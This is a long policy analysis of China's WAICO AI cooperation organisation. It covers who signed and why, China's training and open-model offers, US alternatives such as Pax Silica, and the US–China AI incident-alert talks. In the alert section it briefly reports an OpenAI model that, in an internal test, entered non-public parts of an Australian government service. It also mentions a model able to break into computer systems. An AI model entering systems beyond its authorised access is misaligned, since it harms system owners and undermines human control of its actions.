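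Since the UN has 193 members, more than 60 states must have co-sponsored both texts. For them, co-sponsoring the Chinese resolution did not mean choosing China over the United States. The American text gave governments a common description of trustworthy AI, while the Chinese one gave poorer states a reason to ask for help. Basu (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment essay *China's Pivot on Global AI*, says that the Chinese resolution connected AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty, two themes of China's own programme.

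China then founded the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which it leads with Zambia. The group holds seminars and events at the UN. Basu says the group tabled the July resolution, but China and Zambia launched it only in December 2024, five months after the vote. It reportedly has eighty members, but these are "countries and UN entities", so fewer than eighty are states. Joining commits a government to very little, but the group gave Chinese diplomats a regular audience of officials interested in AI training. Zambia was among the first 29 to sign the WAICO agreement.

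The third step came through BRICS, whose leaders issued a separate statement on AI governance at their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They called for a central role for the UN, respect for national laws and help for developing countries. Seven of the ten BRICS members are on SESEC's list of WAICO signatories; the exceptions are Egypt, India and the United Arab Emirates. Li Qiang proposed WAICO three weeks after the summit, so the statement is evidence of shared views on AI but not of support for a new organisation in Shanghai.

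In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the new institutions China proposed, even though they used Chinese AI products and went to Chinese seminars. Two months later, more than two dozen of them signed. Basu also thought wholesale agreement with China's state-centred view of technology was unlikely, and the signatures do not disprove that.

### Training and application centres

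Xi announced China's offer on 17 July, the day after the signing. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China will provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over the next five years. If the places were shared equally among roughly 130 developing countries, each would get fewer than forty, or about eight a year. If China reserved them all for the other 37 signatories, each would get about 135.

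The value of a training place depends on the course. A two-week seminar for officials and a year of engineering study could both count as one opportunity. Small states might still gain a lot, because a ministry in Lesotho or Dominica may have only a handful of people working on AI. In a larger country such as Indonesia, even several hundred places would make little difference to the supply of engineers.

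Basu notes that China has run workshops and seminars for developing countries for some time, but attendance alone would not show whether officials learned to build or run anything. If China publishes yearly figures, other governments should be able to tell by the end of 2027 whether it is keeping to the average of 1,000.

Over the same five years, China will set up AI application cooperation centres with six regional groups. PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* lists all six: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (a security and economic group with its secretariat in Beijing) and BRICS. The table compares each group's membership as of late 2025 with SESEC's list.

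| Group promised a centre | Members | Members that signed the WAICO agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation | 10 | 9 |
| BRICS (without Saudi Arabia, whose membership is unclear) | 10 | 7 |
| ASEAN | 11 | 7 |
| African Union | 55 | 13 |
| Community of Latin American and Caribbean States | 33 | 5 |
| Arab League | 22 | 3 |

WAICO recruited best in groups that China belongs to and among China's neighbours in Southeast Asia. Every member of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation except India signed. In the Arab League, only Algeria, Oman and Sudan did.

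China has some record of setting up AI centres with other countries. Basu lists a China–BRICS centre for AI development, which opened in Shanghai in January 2025, and a China–Laos centre for AI innovation. According to *South-South cooperation*, a short analysis by Tao (2025) for the consultancy Sinolytics, the Laos centre was helping the country develop its own large language model. A joint laboratory with ASEAN had helped Malaysia create a model that follows Islamic law, which Tao calls the first of its kind, and another with Brazil was working on AI for farm machinery.

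Tao wrote in August 2025, when two of the three projects were still under way, and does not report how many people use the results. But all three countries had some practical cooperation with China before they signed the WAICO agreement a year later.

Chinese officials have also claimed results that have little to do with aid. The Gansu provincial government's *Working together to advance AI* mentions AI-powered clinics in Saudi Arabia and self-driving technology in Singapore's logistics industry. Both countries are rich, and neither is on SESEC's list. These examples show that Chinese products sell abroad, not that China is helping countries that cannot afford them.

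### Weather warnings and open models

Xi also promised thirty countries access to a Chinese AI weather tool that provides early warnings, PBS reported. AI Central identifies it as the Mazu system and gives a five-year timetable. This may be the easiest of the four parts of the offer to check, since it only requires finding out whether each country receives the warnings. The tool's value will depend on local conditions, because a flood forecast saves lives only if a government can reach the people at risk, and many of the countries that most need warnings have few weather stations and patchy telephone networks.

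The fourth inducement is open-weight models, though Chinese companies supply them and Xi gave no number or date for them. At the Shanghai conference, Moonshot presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and planned to publish its weights on 27 July, according to AI Central. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that Moonshot acknowledged K3 trailed the best American models of the time overall, but said it beat slightly older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5.

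A model of that size is free to copy but expensive to run. If each parameter takes one byte, K3 needs 2.8 terabytes of memory for the parameters alone, which takes a lot of AI hardware. Smaller open models need far less and may be enough for a health ministry. None of Xi's pledges included chips. At the same conference, the Chinese company Huawei showed a computing cluster of 8,192 chips, made without American semiconductors, and Tao lists Huawei's chips and cloud services among the exports that China's AI partnerships promote. A country that accepts the free model may therefore end up paying China for the machines to run it.

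Companies can also hold their models back, as Z.ai did for a time with GLM-5.3.

None of the four inducements depends on signing the WAICO agreement. The training places are for developing countries in general, the centres are for regional groups, and anyone can download an open model. Financial Express names India, which has not signed, among the countries that could take part in the application centres. China could still favour signatories when it hands out places or chooses the thirty countries for the weather system. But the offer as announced gives a government little reason to sign, so the signatories must have had other reasons.

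### Motives in the signatories' own words

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, attended the Shanghai conference and praised China's leadership in founding WAICO. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he thought it could become a leading international institution on AI. Zhaslan Madiyev, a deputy prime minister and Kazakhstan's minister for AI, signed for his country. Kazakhstan gives AI a high rank in its government, so it has an obvious interest in being present from the start. But Tokayev was a guest and the host's news agency reported his praise, so it is little evidence of what Kazakhstan expects to get.

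Iran has been more specific. Fatemizadeh, the official who disclosed its proposal for an ethics department, described an exchange between China, which has strong technology in certain fields, and Iran, which has skilled people, theoretical knowledge and places to apply AI. According to Tehran Times, he did not want a few nations to monopolize the benefits of AI. American sanctions restrict Iran's access to Western technology, so it has fewer alternatives than most signatories. Iran's ambassador, Abdolreza Rahmani-Fazli, stressed that the country was joining as a founding member.

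According to allAfrica, Sudan's ambassador, Omar Issa Ahmed, thanked China for creating what he called the first international organisation that specialises in AI cooperation. Sudan has been at war since 2023 and has little capacity to use AI. Its government may value recognition as a founder of WAICO as much as anything the organisation does.

Russia has its own AI companies and does not need the training, so it belongs to the coalition for other reasons. Klerk.ru describes WAICO as one of several forums, alongside the UN dialogue, BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and ASEAN, where Russia promotes its own approach to governing AI.

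The officials who signed also differed in rank. Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, and Togo sent its digital minister, Cina Lawson, which suggests that both governments were mainly interested in economic or technical benefits. The acting head of Vietnam's embassy in Beijing signed for Vietnam. Rank is only a rough guide to a government's interest, because diplomats sign many treaties for convenience, but a government that hopes to gain a lot from an organisation will usually send someone who can negotiate for it.

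### Signing as a hedge

Several signatories work closely with the United States or Europe and had no reason to give that up. In foreign policy, a hedge is a tie that a state forms with one power to protect itself in case its relations with another go wrong.

According to The Rio Times, Brazil signed up to a Chinese-led organisation while advancing an AI bill, PL 2338, that follows the EU's risk-based approach to regulation. Brazil also belongs to the Global Partnership on AI and agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The newspaper argues that founding members help shape an organisation's early rules, which would give Brazil a reason to join early even if it doubted China's aims.

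This is the newspaper's interpretation, not Brazil's stated policy. The bill began in Brazil's Senate, while the president's government decided to sign the agreement, so the two may not be parts of a single plan. Either way, Brazil remains free to write EU-style rules, since WAICO's agreement does not require members to change their laws. It can hold both positions as long as WAICO's standards remain voluntary.

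Indonesia describes its foreign policy as "free and active", meaning that it avoids joining blocs but takes part in many organisations. It seeks closer economic and technological ties with both China and the United States, according to Sajid's (2026) report for Turkey's Anadolu news agency, *China urges Indonesia to back global AI initiative amid US rivalry*. Five weeks after Indonesia signed, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, was in Jakarta asking for strong support for WAICO, which suggests that China did not think the signature had settled Indonesia's position.

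Kenya's position is clearer from its memberships than from anything it has said about WAICO. It agreed to the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and a year later became the only African founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes. It then signed the WAICO agreement on the first day. The network works on testing advanced models, while WAICO's functions concern access, skills and coordination, so a government could reasonably join both. Kenya may have signed more to get different kinds of help from different partners than to hedge between them.

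Serbia and Senegal, like Brazil, belong to the Global Partnership on AI. Serbia and Georgia are also candidates to join the EU, although Georgia's government has paused its accession talks. If either country joined, it would have to apply the AI Act over any conflicting WAICO standard. By contrast, Belarus, Cuba, Iran and Russia are under American sanctions, and joining WAICO did little harm to their relations with Washington.

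China has publicly accepted that its partners will deal with others. When a reporter asked in August about the American plan for a warning letter, Chinese spokesman Lin Jian replied that all countries had the right to choose their partners and AI models (Sajid, 2026, *China says nations free to choose AI models*). The reply suits China, since most of the pressure to choose was coming from Washington, but it also makes it harder for China to object if WAICO's members adopt European rules or buy American models.

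### Guterres in Shanghai

António Guterres attended both the signing ceremony and the conference the next day. Xinhua reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. He also said that all humanity must shape a technology that will shape its future, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

In the first remark, the closest he came to an endorsement, he treated WAICO as a legitimate result of earlier Chinese diplomacy. But he did not say that the result was good, and only two of his words are quoted, inside a Chinese state agency's sentence. His other remarks are about participation in general, and they support any institution that admits the states others left out, including the UN's own dialogue.

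As Secretary-General, Guterres could attend the ceremony and encourage cooperation, but only member states can decide what the UN recognises or funds, and the General Assembly has not adopted WAICO as its instrument. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so WAICO's working relationship with the UN will depend on his successor. His attendance did help China. According to AI Central, it gave WAICO a legitimacy that a purely Chinese initiative would have lacked, and The Rio Times wrote of "a measure of multilateral visibility".

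### Degrees of acceptance

Chinese accounts of support for the programme often move between quite different things. The table puts the available counts side by side.

| Form of acceptance | Extent by early December 2026 | What it commits a government to |
|---|---|---|
| Co-sponsoring China's 2024 UN resolution | More than 140 states | A position on a non-binding text |
| Attending the 2026 Shanghai conference | 102 countries and international organisations | Nothing |
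| Signing the WAICO agreement | 38 states | Not defeating the treaty's purpose |
| Ratifying or accepting it | 2 states, China and Russia | Membership, once the agreement is in force |
| Paying contributions | None yet due | A yearly share of the budget |

The attendance figure comes from the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Like the figure for the group of friends, it counts international organisations as well as countries, so fewer than 102 states attended. Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) names Thailand's leader among those present, but Thailand is not on SESEC's list. Attendance is weak evidence of support, because governments have many reasons to go to a large trade show in Shanghai.

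Participation fell quickly as the commitment grew. About one in four of the states that co-sponsored China's resolution could have gone on to sign the agreement, and only two signatories have so far completed their domestic procedures, though parliaments are often slow to ratify. The size of contributions will be a better test of commitment, because WAICO's members do not yet know what joining will cost.

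Copying China's rules would be a deeper form of acceptance than any in the table, but it is hard to identify. Basu observes that internet shutdowns, blocking and surveillance are spreading in democracies such as India and Indonesia as well as in Iran and Russia, and attributes this mainly to domestic politics, not to imitation of China. A government that censors chatbots may have learned the method from Beijing or decided to censor them for its own reasons. Brazil's AI bill shows that a government can sign China's treaty while its legislature follows the EU's model.

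In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. The median across those countries was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Just over half trusted their own government.

These figures are evidence against the claim that the world is looking to China for answers, but they are weaker evidence about WAICO. Pew ran the survey before China proposed the organisation, and it asked about China's ability to regulate AI, not about training or cheap models. A Kenyan might distrust Chinese regulation and still want Kenya to accept Chinese help. Many of the 25 countries surveyed are wealthy allies of the United States, and only four (Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa) later signed the agreement, so the median mostly describes the publics of countries that did not sign.

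### Dependence, and the cost of staying out

The main objection to China's offer is that countries that accept it will come to depend on China. Basu points out that Chinese companies such as Huawei are already critical to the AI infrastructure of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America. This gives Beijing influence over how those countries use the technology and over its technical standards. He also mentions allegations that Chinese companies have put back doors in such equipment for spying. The censorship in Chinese models can also spread to countries that use them.

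SESEC raises a related worry about standards. Most of the signatories have limited technical ability, so WAICO could be open to all and still spread Chinese-led standards by default, without a vote. If most members run Chinese models on Chinese equipment, engineers will naturally write their standards around both. SESEC compares the pattern to the Belt and Road programme but leaves open whether this will happen.

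The counterargument is that staying out would leave a country worse off. Chinese products are often cheaper and easier to deploy than Western ones, as Basu acknowledges, and a poor country that refuses them may have no AI services at all. The United States also wants others to depend on it. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the world should use American AI "from the bottom up", including its chips. A rival American-led group, Pax Silica, organises supply chains for chips and minerals among trusted partners.

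American supply has proved unreliable too. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had to shut out foreign nationals, and because it could not immediately check every user's nationality, it suspended access more widely. Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Financial Express. A foreign hospital or tax office that relied on those models would have lost them for more than two weeks because of a decision its own government had no part in.

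A country's dependence on its supplier varies with what it accepts. Nobody can withdraw a model that the country's engineers have downloaded, although they may need the developer's help to keep it secure. Cloud services and chips give the supplier more power, since it can refuse repairs, raise prices or end the contract. Training courses carry the least risk, particularly if they teach people to modify and test models from any country.

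The reply is stronger for the technology than for the treaty. Countries that stay out of WAICO can still download Chinese models, send officials to the training programmes and use the regional centres. They give up WAICO's platform for matching suppliers with customers, and a vote on its standards. For a government whose hospitals will run Chinese software in any case, that vote may be the best reason to sign. The vote is most useful to members with enough specialists to read a draft standard closely, and many of the smallest signatories do not yet have them.

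## How the United States, Europe and India have responded

None of the 37 governments known to have signed WAICO's founding agreement belongs to the G7 or the European Union. The unidentified 38th signatory almost certainly does not either, because Chinese officials would very likely have publicized such a signature.

A country that has not signed may object or may only lack interest. The United States has publicly objected to global AI rules of any kind. The views of the EU, Britain, Japan and India on WAICO are harder to establish, and the institutions they have joined are a better guide to what they want than their missing signatures.

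### Trump's objection to global rules

Donald Trump told a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI, and would not allow such regulation, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Xi was hosting the annual leaders' meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific. Trump also called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management.

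Trump spoke of "SI", short for "super intelligence", the term his administration has used in place of "artificial intelligence" since an executive order in September (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, but American official documents now use it for ordinary AI as well.

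The United States had already declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration in 2025, but it does not oppose all international coordination. At a G7 press conference in June 2026, Trump's officials and the heads of leading AI companies discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global AI standards, according to *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). In September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, led talks on AI at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. Trump seems to have used "globalist" to describe rules from a worldwide body that the United States does not lead.

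Taken literally, his objection hardly applies to WAICO, whose members can coordinate their policies but cannot regulate anyone. American officials probably object instead to other governments joining a Chinese-led organisation that will coordinate standards. The State Department's draft letter against "duplicative initiatives" fits that reading, since a government worried about duplication wants countries to join its own project.

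### Selling American AI

Washington's alternative to WAICO is mostly commercial. On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published its AI action plan, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for uses such as healthcare or farming. Federal agencies can support the packages with loans and guarantees.

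These packages could help a country far more than a Chinese training course, because they include the computing power that is missing from Xi's pledges. But the packages are sold, and a poor government would have to repay the loans. China's training places and weather warnings are small contributions, but they come as aid.

Trump has since made the American offer less certain. On 20 November 2026 he announced penalties for companies that try to build data centres abroad, and said "we're not going to allow our companies" to do so, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Governments that buy cloud services often want the servers on their own territory, where their courts have authority over the data. Carrying out Trump's threat would force foreign customers to use data centres in the United States or build their own with American chips.

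### Pax Silica

The other American project is Pax Silica, a group the State Department launched in December 2025 to protect AI supply chains. On 11 December Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed its founding declaration with Japan's ambassador in Washington, as shown in The Standard's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China*. The group covers semiconductors, critical minerals, energy and advanced manufacturing.

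On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, ten governments signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. In the full text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, they agree on what they want to protect together:

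- sensitive technologies, meaning goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage
- critical infrastructure, including ports, energy and communications networks, and the digital platforms that coordinate them

The signers also agreed to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, on pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure logistics sites, and the security of AI itself. The declaration sets no penalties and creates no court or staff, so it is about as binding as the Bletchley Declaration. It may still have practical effects, because the signers said they would cooperate in enforcing their own national rules on sensitive technology.

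The Netherlands did not sign the November text, although TRT Haber's *ABD ve 9 ülke, yapay zekada tedarik zinciri ve altyapı güvenliği için* lists it as a member of Pax Silica. Its absence matters because companies need machines from the Dutch equipment maker ASML to make the most advanced chips.

The ten governments did not name China, but Chinese officials took the pact as aimed at their country. Asked about it the next day, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI was a shared asset of humanity and that nobody should draw lines "along ideological differences" or form "exclusive groupings", Tseng reports.

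Mao's complaint about ideology does not fit the list of signatories, which includes two Gulf monarchies and several democracies. Each of the ten can supply money, energy, chips or engineers. Her complaint about exclusiveness is fairer, because the list has no African or Latin American government and India is the only signatory that is not a rich country.

That also limits how far Pax Silica competes with WAICO. None of the 37 WAICO signatories whose names are public has signed the San Francisco Declaration. But most WAICO states have little part in making advanced chips, and Pax Silica offers them neither training nor cheaper access to AI, so it is not an alternative to the Chinese offer for countries such as Togo or Lesotho.

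### How export controls help China's case

In the days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, another example of the "overstretching" of national security that Xi has complained about. Chinese companies that could not import these chips had been able to rent time on them abroad. Experts said the rule closed a loophole worth billions of dollars in Nvidia chips, according to an Associated Press report published by WFTV, *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule.

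The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China may still buy Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, under licence, but had ordered few because it was building its own supply. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump wants to sell China only "older chips" and said he could accept selling none. He also gave the usual argument against restricting sales, that China will make its own chips if it cannot buy them.

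The new rule affects countries beyond the two rivals. A data-centre owner in Malaysia who rents machines to Chinese customers must now take account of a decision made in Washington. Whether or not the rule is justified, it gives Chinese diplomats a useful example of one state's security policy limiting another state's business.

The suspension of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 did more to help China's argument, because it affected America's allies. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the Trump administration had pressed Anthropic to disable the models worldwide in response to a hacking incident linked to China. If so, British and Japanese customers lost access because American officials were worried about Chinese hackers. Financial Express placed less responsibility on Washington, reporting that Anthropic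 itself had widened the suspension.

An American official could reasonably reply that a model able to break into computer systems is a real danger, and that containing it was worth a suspension of less than three weeks. Foreign customers still have to plan for the next interruption, whatever its cause.

The episode supports having more than one supplier, but not the stronger conclusion that Chinese officials draw. China could interrupt its supply too. Quartz (2026) reported that in July Chinese authorities were already discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models, while American officials were considering restrictions on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Three months later, China introduced its own export controls on AI.

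### What China sought at APEC

China chaired APEC in 2026, which let it set the programme and draft the documents. This was a chance to see how much influence China has over a text on AI when it is the host. Xi had promoted WAICO at the previous year's meeting, saying he hoped it would supply the world with "public goods on AI" by cooperating on strategies, rules and technical standards (Xi (2025), in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at Session II*).

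China began early, with a July meeting of digital ministers in Chengdu whose theme paired AI with the "empowerment" of an Asia-Pacific community (APEC (2026)). On 24 July, officials, company leaders and researchers there issued a statement calling for cooperation in four areas. The statement followed a forum on "Promoting AI Development for Good and for All" (APEC (2026)), a phrase Chinese officials often use.

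On 16 November, at the last meeting of senior officials before the summit, China proposed a separate statement on the digital economy and AI for human well-being. The statement would have encouraged wider use of AI while addressing the risks of unsafe development and widening digital gaps, according to the Egyptian news site elbalad.news. The next day Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials' meetings, said members had reached "an important consensus" on AI (CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*).

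Taiwan's delegation described difficult negotiations over the leaders' text, which China had hoped to settle by the evening of 17 November but did not. The disputes concerned concepts, names and vocabulary, including whether to write "AI" or "SI", according to UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026). The leaders adopted the document, the Shenzhen Outlook, on 19 November.

| Subject | What China sought or observers expected | What the leaders adopted |
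|---|---|---|
| Regulation of AI | A main theme of China's year as chair | Praise for APEC's efforts to advance discussions, such as its 2025 AI initiative |
| Wider use of AI | A statement on the digital economy and AI for human well-being | A statement on emerging technologies for jobs and prosperity |
| Risks | Action on unsafe development | Encouragement to address data breaches, online scams and deliberate misuse |
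| Unequal access | Action against widening digital gaps | An aim to close digital gaps |

The first row comes from the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, which reported that observers had expected China to push for AI regulation, but that the final text only commended existing work. By that account, the leaders endorsed neither new rules nor WAICO. The statement on jobs in the second row may be what remained of China's proposal, but the reports do not connect the two.

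The change in the third row matters most for safety. "Unsafe development" would cover a laboratory that builds a system it cannot control. In the English passage quoted in TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime*, the leaders instead mention the "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies", which points to criminals. The quoted passage does not mention AI, although TASS, the Russian state news agency, put it in the headline and UDN's Chinese account mentions malicious use of AI. Leaving the term out also avoids a choice between "AI" and "SI".

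Chinese accounts were much more enthusiastic. Foreign minister Wang Yi called the Outlook the most consequential achievement in APEC's history, according to The Standard's *Chinese Foreign Minister hails 'Shenzhen Outlook' as milestone as APEC summit concludes* (2026). City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) described it as a four-year roadmap for AI governance, among other things. The article's summary lists measures on trade, energy, farming and business travel but none for governing AI, and notes that the text is voluntary and non-binding.

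### How much the APEC result proves

In 2025, under South Korea's chairmanship, the leaders of the same 21 economies adopted a separate AI initiative for 2026 to 2030. It was a fuller text than anything on AI in the Shenzhen Outlook. The Korean president's office called it the first global agreement on AI cooperation to include both the United States and China (The Korea Herald's *Gyeongju Declaration casts APEC’s new creed around AI, culture industry* (2025)), although both had already signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

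The comparison is slightly unfair to China. The leaders had already adopted a five-year initiative in 2025, so they had less need for another. The American preference for "SI" was also not yet official policy when South Korea was negotiating.

APEC works by consensus, so any member can keep a sentence out. The Outlook therefore shows what the least willing government would accept, but little about what most members wanted. Taiwan's delegation warned against treating the disagreements as simply American and Chinese. Even so, China did not have a majority of members behind it. Only six of the 21 economies are known to have signed the WAICO agreement: Brunei, China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Russia and Vietnam.

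The host also replaced the usual title, "declaration", with "Outlook", a person familiar with the matter told Reuters, according to UDN. Xinhua still called the document a declaration. The source gave no reason for the change, but a softer title may have made agreement easier.

### The separate channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump is hostile to global rules but has still talked to China about AI. The two governments had already met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024, under Joe Biden. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. China's officials seemed to regard that dialogue as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the Americans treated it as a security matter (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China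 AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*).

The present talks grew out of Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026. According to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), China confirmed afterwards that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, and both were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. In July Reuters reported that Bessent would lead the American side in September. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the two sides to start with basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model.

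Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after 28 countries joined WAICO, China's new organisation (Asia Times, 2026). The dates do not support this explanation, because China had confirmed the dialogue in May, two months before any government signed the WAICO agreement.

Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Before the meeting, he said Washington was open to discussing "shared risks" and that he expected the talks to cover both open-weight models and those that companies keep private. The United States proposed a "notification mechanism" there for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the first AI dialogue between the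 two countries under their trade talks.

Xi visited Washington the same week, and he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue" and continued to use "AI". The next meeting was due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

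According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the next round to cover three subjects. Each government would have a direct way to alert the other to a serious incident involving its models. The two would also exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and discuss how to keep human judgement in command of important decisions.

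Both governments' accounts mention the alert channel, but China's public summary did not list the other two subjects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, criticises China for not publishing clear objectives of its own and so leaving the United States to shape much of the agenda.

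### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, a few hours after Trump's speech against global regulation. Xi asked for closer communication to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account also reports that Trump called for cooperation, but it mentions no agreed safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes.

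The Americans made the larger claims, after they had flown home. On 20 November Trump said he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" for AI because the technology might be "too super". He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when officials would negotiate them. KJZZ called this a new move by a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win the AI race. The plan is consistent with his speech if he objects to rules from many governments but not to a deal between two.

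On the same day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would go further than Xi's 2024 understanding with Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither government put it in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Nobody has defined a "major" operation or said how much involvement would be enough. An officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets would satisfy the agreement as Bessent described it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

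Reports of the summit describe a conversation between the two presidents, not a formal session of the AI dialogue. According to UDN, both governments had confirmed that session for a later date, 27 November, but it remains unclear whether officials met that day. By the end of the Shenzhen trip, no public text existed for either the "guardrails" or the alert channel.

### What would set off an alert

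Bessent has said that an alert would follow a "serious incident" involving one government's models. The term has no public definition. Stephen Wu, an investor who follows the talks, asked whether it would cover a stolen model, a break-in by an AI system or a market crash, and who would answer at each end (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The governments also have not said what the recipient of a warning should do.

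In June 2026 an OpenAI model in an internal test entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. Had the service been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have taken an intrusion from an American company for an attack. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a hotline would help in such a case, as crisis lines between Washington and Moscow did in the Cold War. But he says the American and Chinese governments still lack shared criteria for when to call.

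For an alert to work, a laboratory has to notice that its model has misbehaved and tell its government. Officials then have to judge the incident serious, reach the right person in the other government and be believed. The presidents have dealt only with the call between governments. In the United States, federal arrangements for the most powerful models are voluntary, and companies that must report incidents under state laws report them to state officials. China's rules on public chatbots do not cover models that a laboratory uses internally. Either government could therefore fail to send a warning because it had not learned of the incident.

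Open-weight models raise another difficulty. Once a Chinese company has published a model, a criminal group anywhere can modify it and use it in an attack, and the company and Beijing may never find out. It is unclear whether such an attack would count as an incident involving China's models. Brookings lists open models among the matters the two sides still have to settle, along with who should take part and how the talks relate to export controls.

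Export controls are hard to keep out of the talks because the negotiators, Bessent and He Lifeng, also handle tariffs and trade. That gives each the authority to make concessions, but either could hold up safety work to gain something on another issue. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. He considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

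The channel is useful to other countries because it could prevent a misunderstanding between the two governments most able to cause one. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks it could also set a precedent for others. But other countries are not part of it, including Australia, whose service OpenAI's model entered. China has told developing countries that a handful of states should not control AI, so it would be awkward for Beijing if the most important safety arrangement had only two members.

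### What the EU, Britain and Japan back instead

These governments can stay out of WAICO without refusing to join. States that did not sign can still apply later, and no deadline forces them to explain why they have not joined. Their absence is weaker evidence of an objection than a public refusal would be, especially so soon after the signing.

The EU has put its diplomatic effort into the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Parties must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each government may either apply the convention's duties directly or take other suitable measures. Activities that protect national security are exempt. WAICO's agreement, by contrast, does not require members to protect their citizens from government use of AI.

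In September 2026 the convention was still not in force, and only the EU had ratified it. Britain and the United States signed on the first day, in September 2024, and Japan signed in February 2025. Georgia was also among the first signatories and later signed the WAICO agreement, which shows that a government can belong to both.

For many countries, the convention is harder to join than WAICO. Under Article 31, a state that is outside the Council of Europe and did not help negotiate the text can join only after the convention takes effect, and then only if it is invited and every existing party consents. No African or South Asian state took part in the negotiations, so Kenya and Bangladesh, for example, cannot join yet, though either could join WAICO with the approval of its Council. European officials cannot yet offer their treaty to most of the countries China is courting, although they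 can fairly argue that it protects people better.

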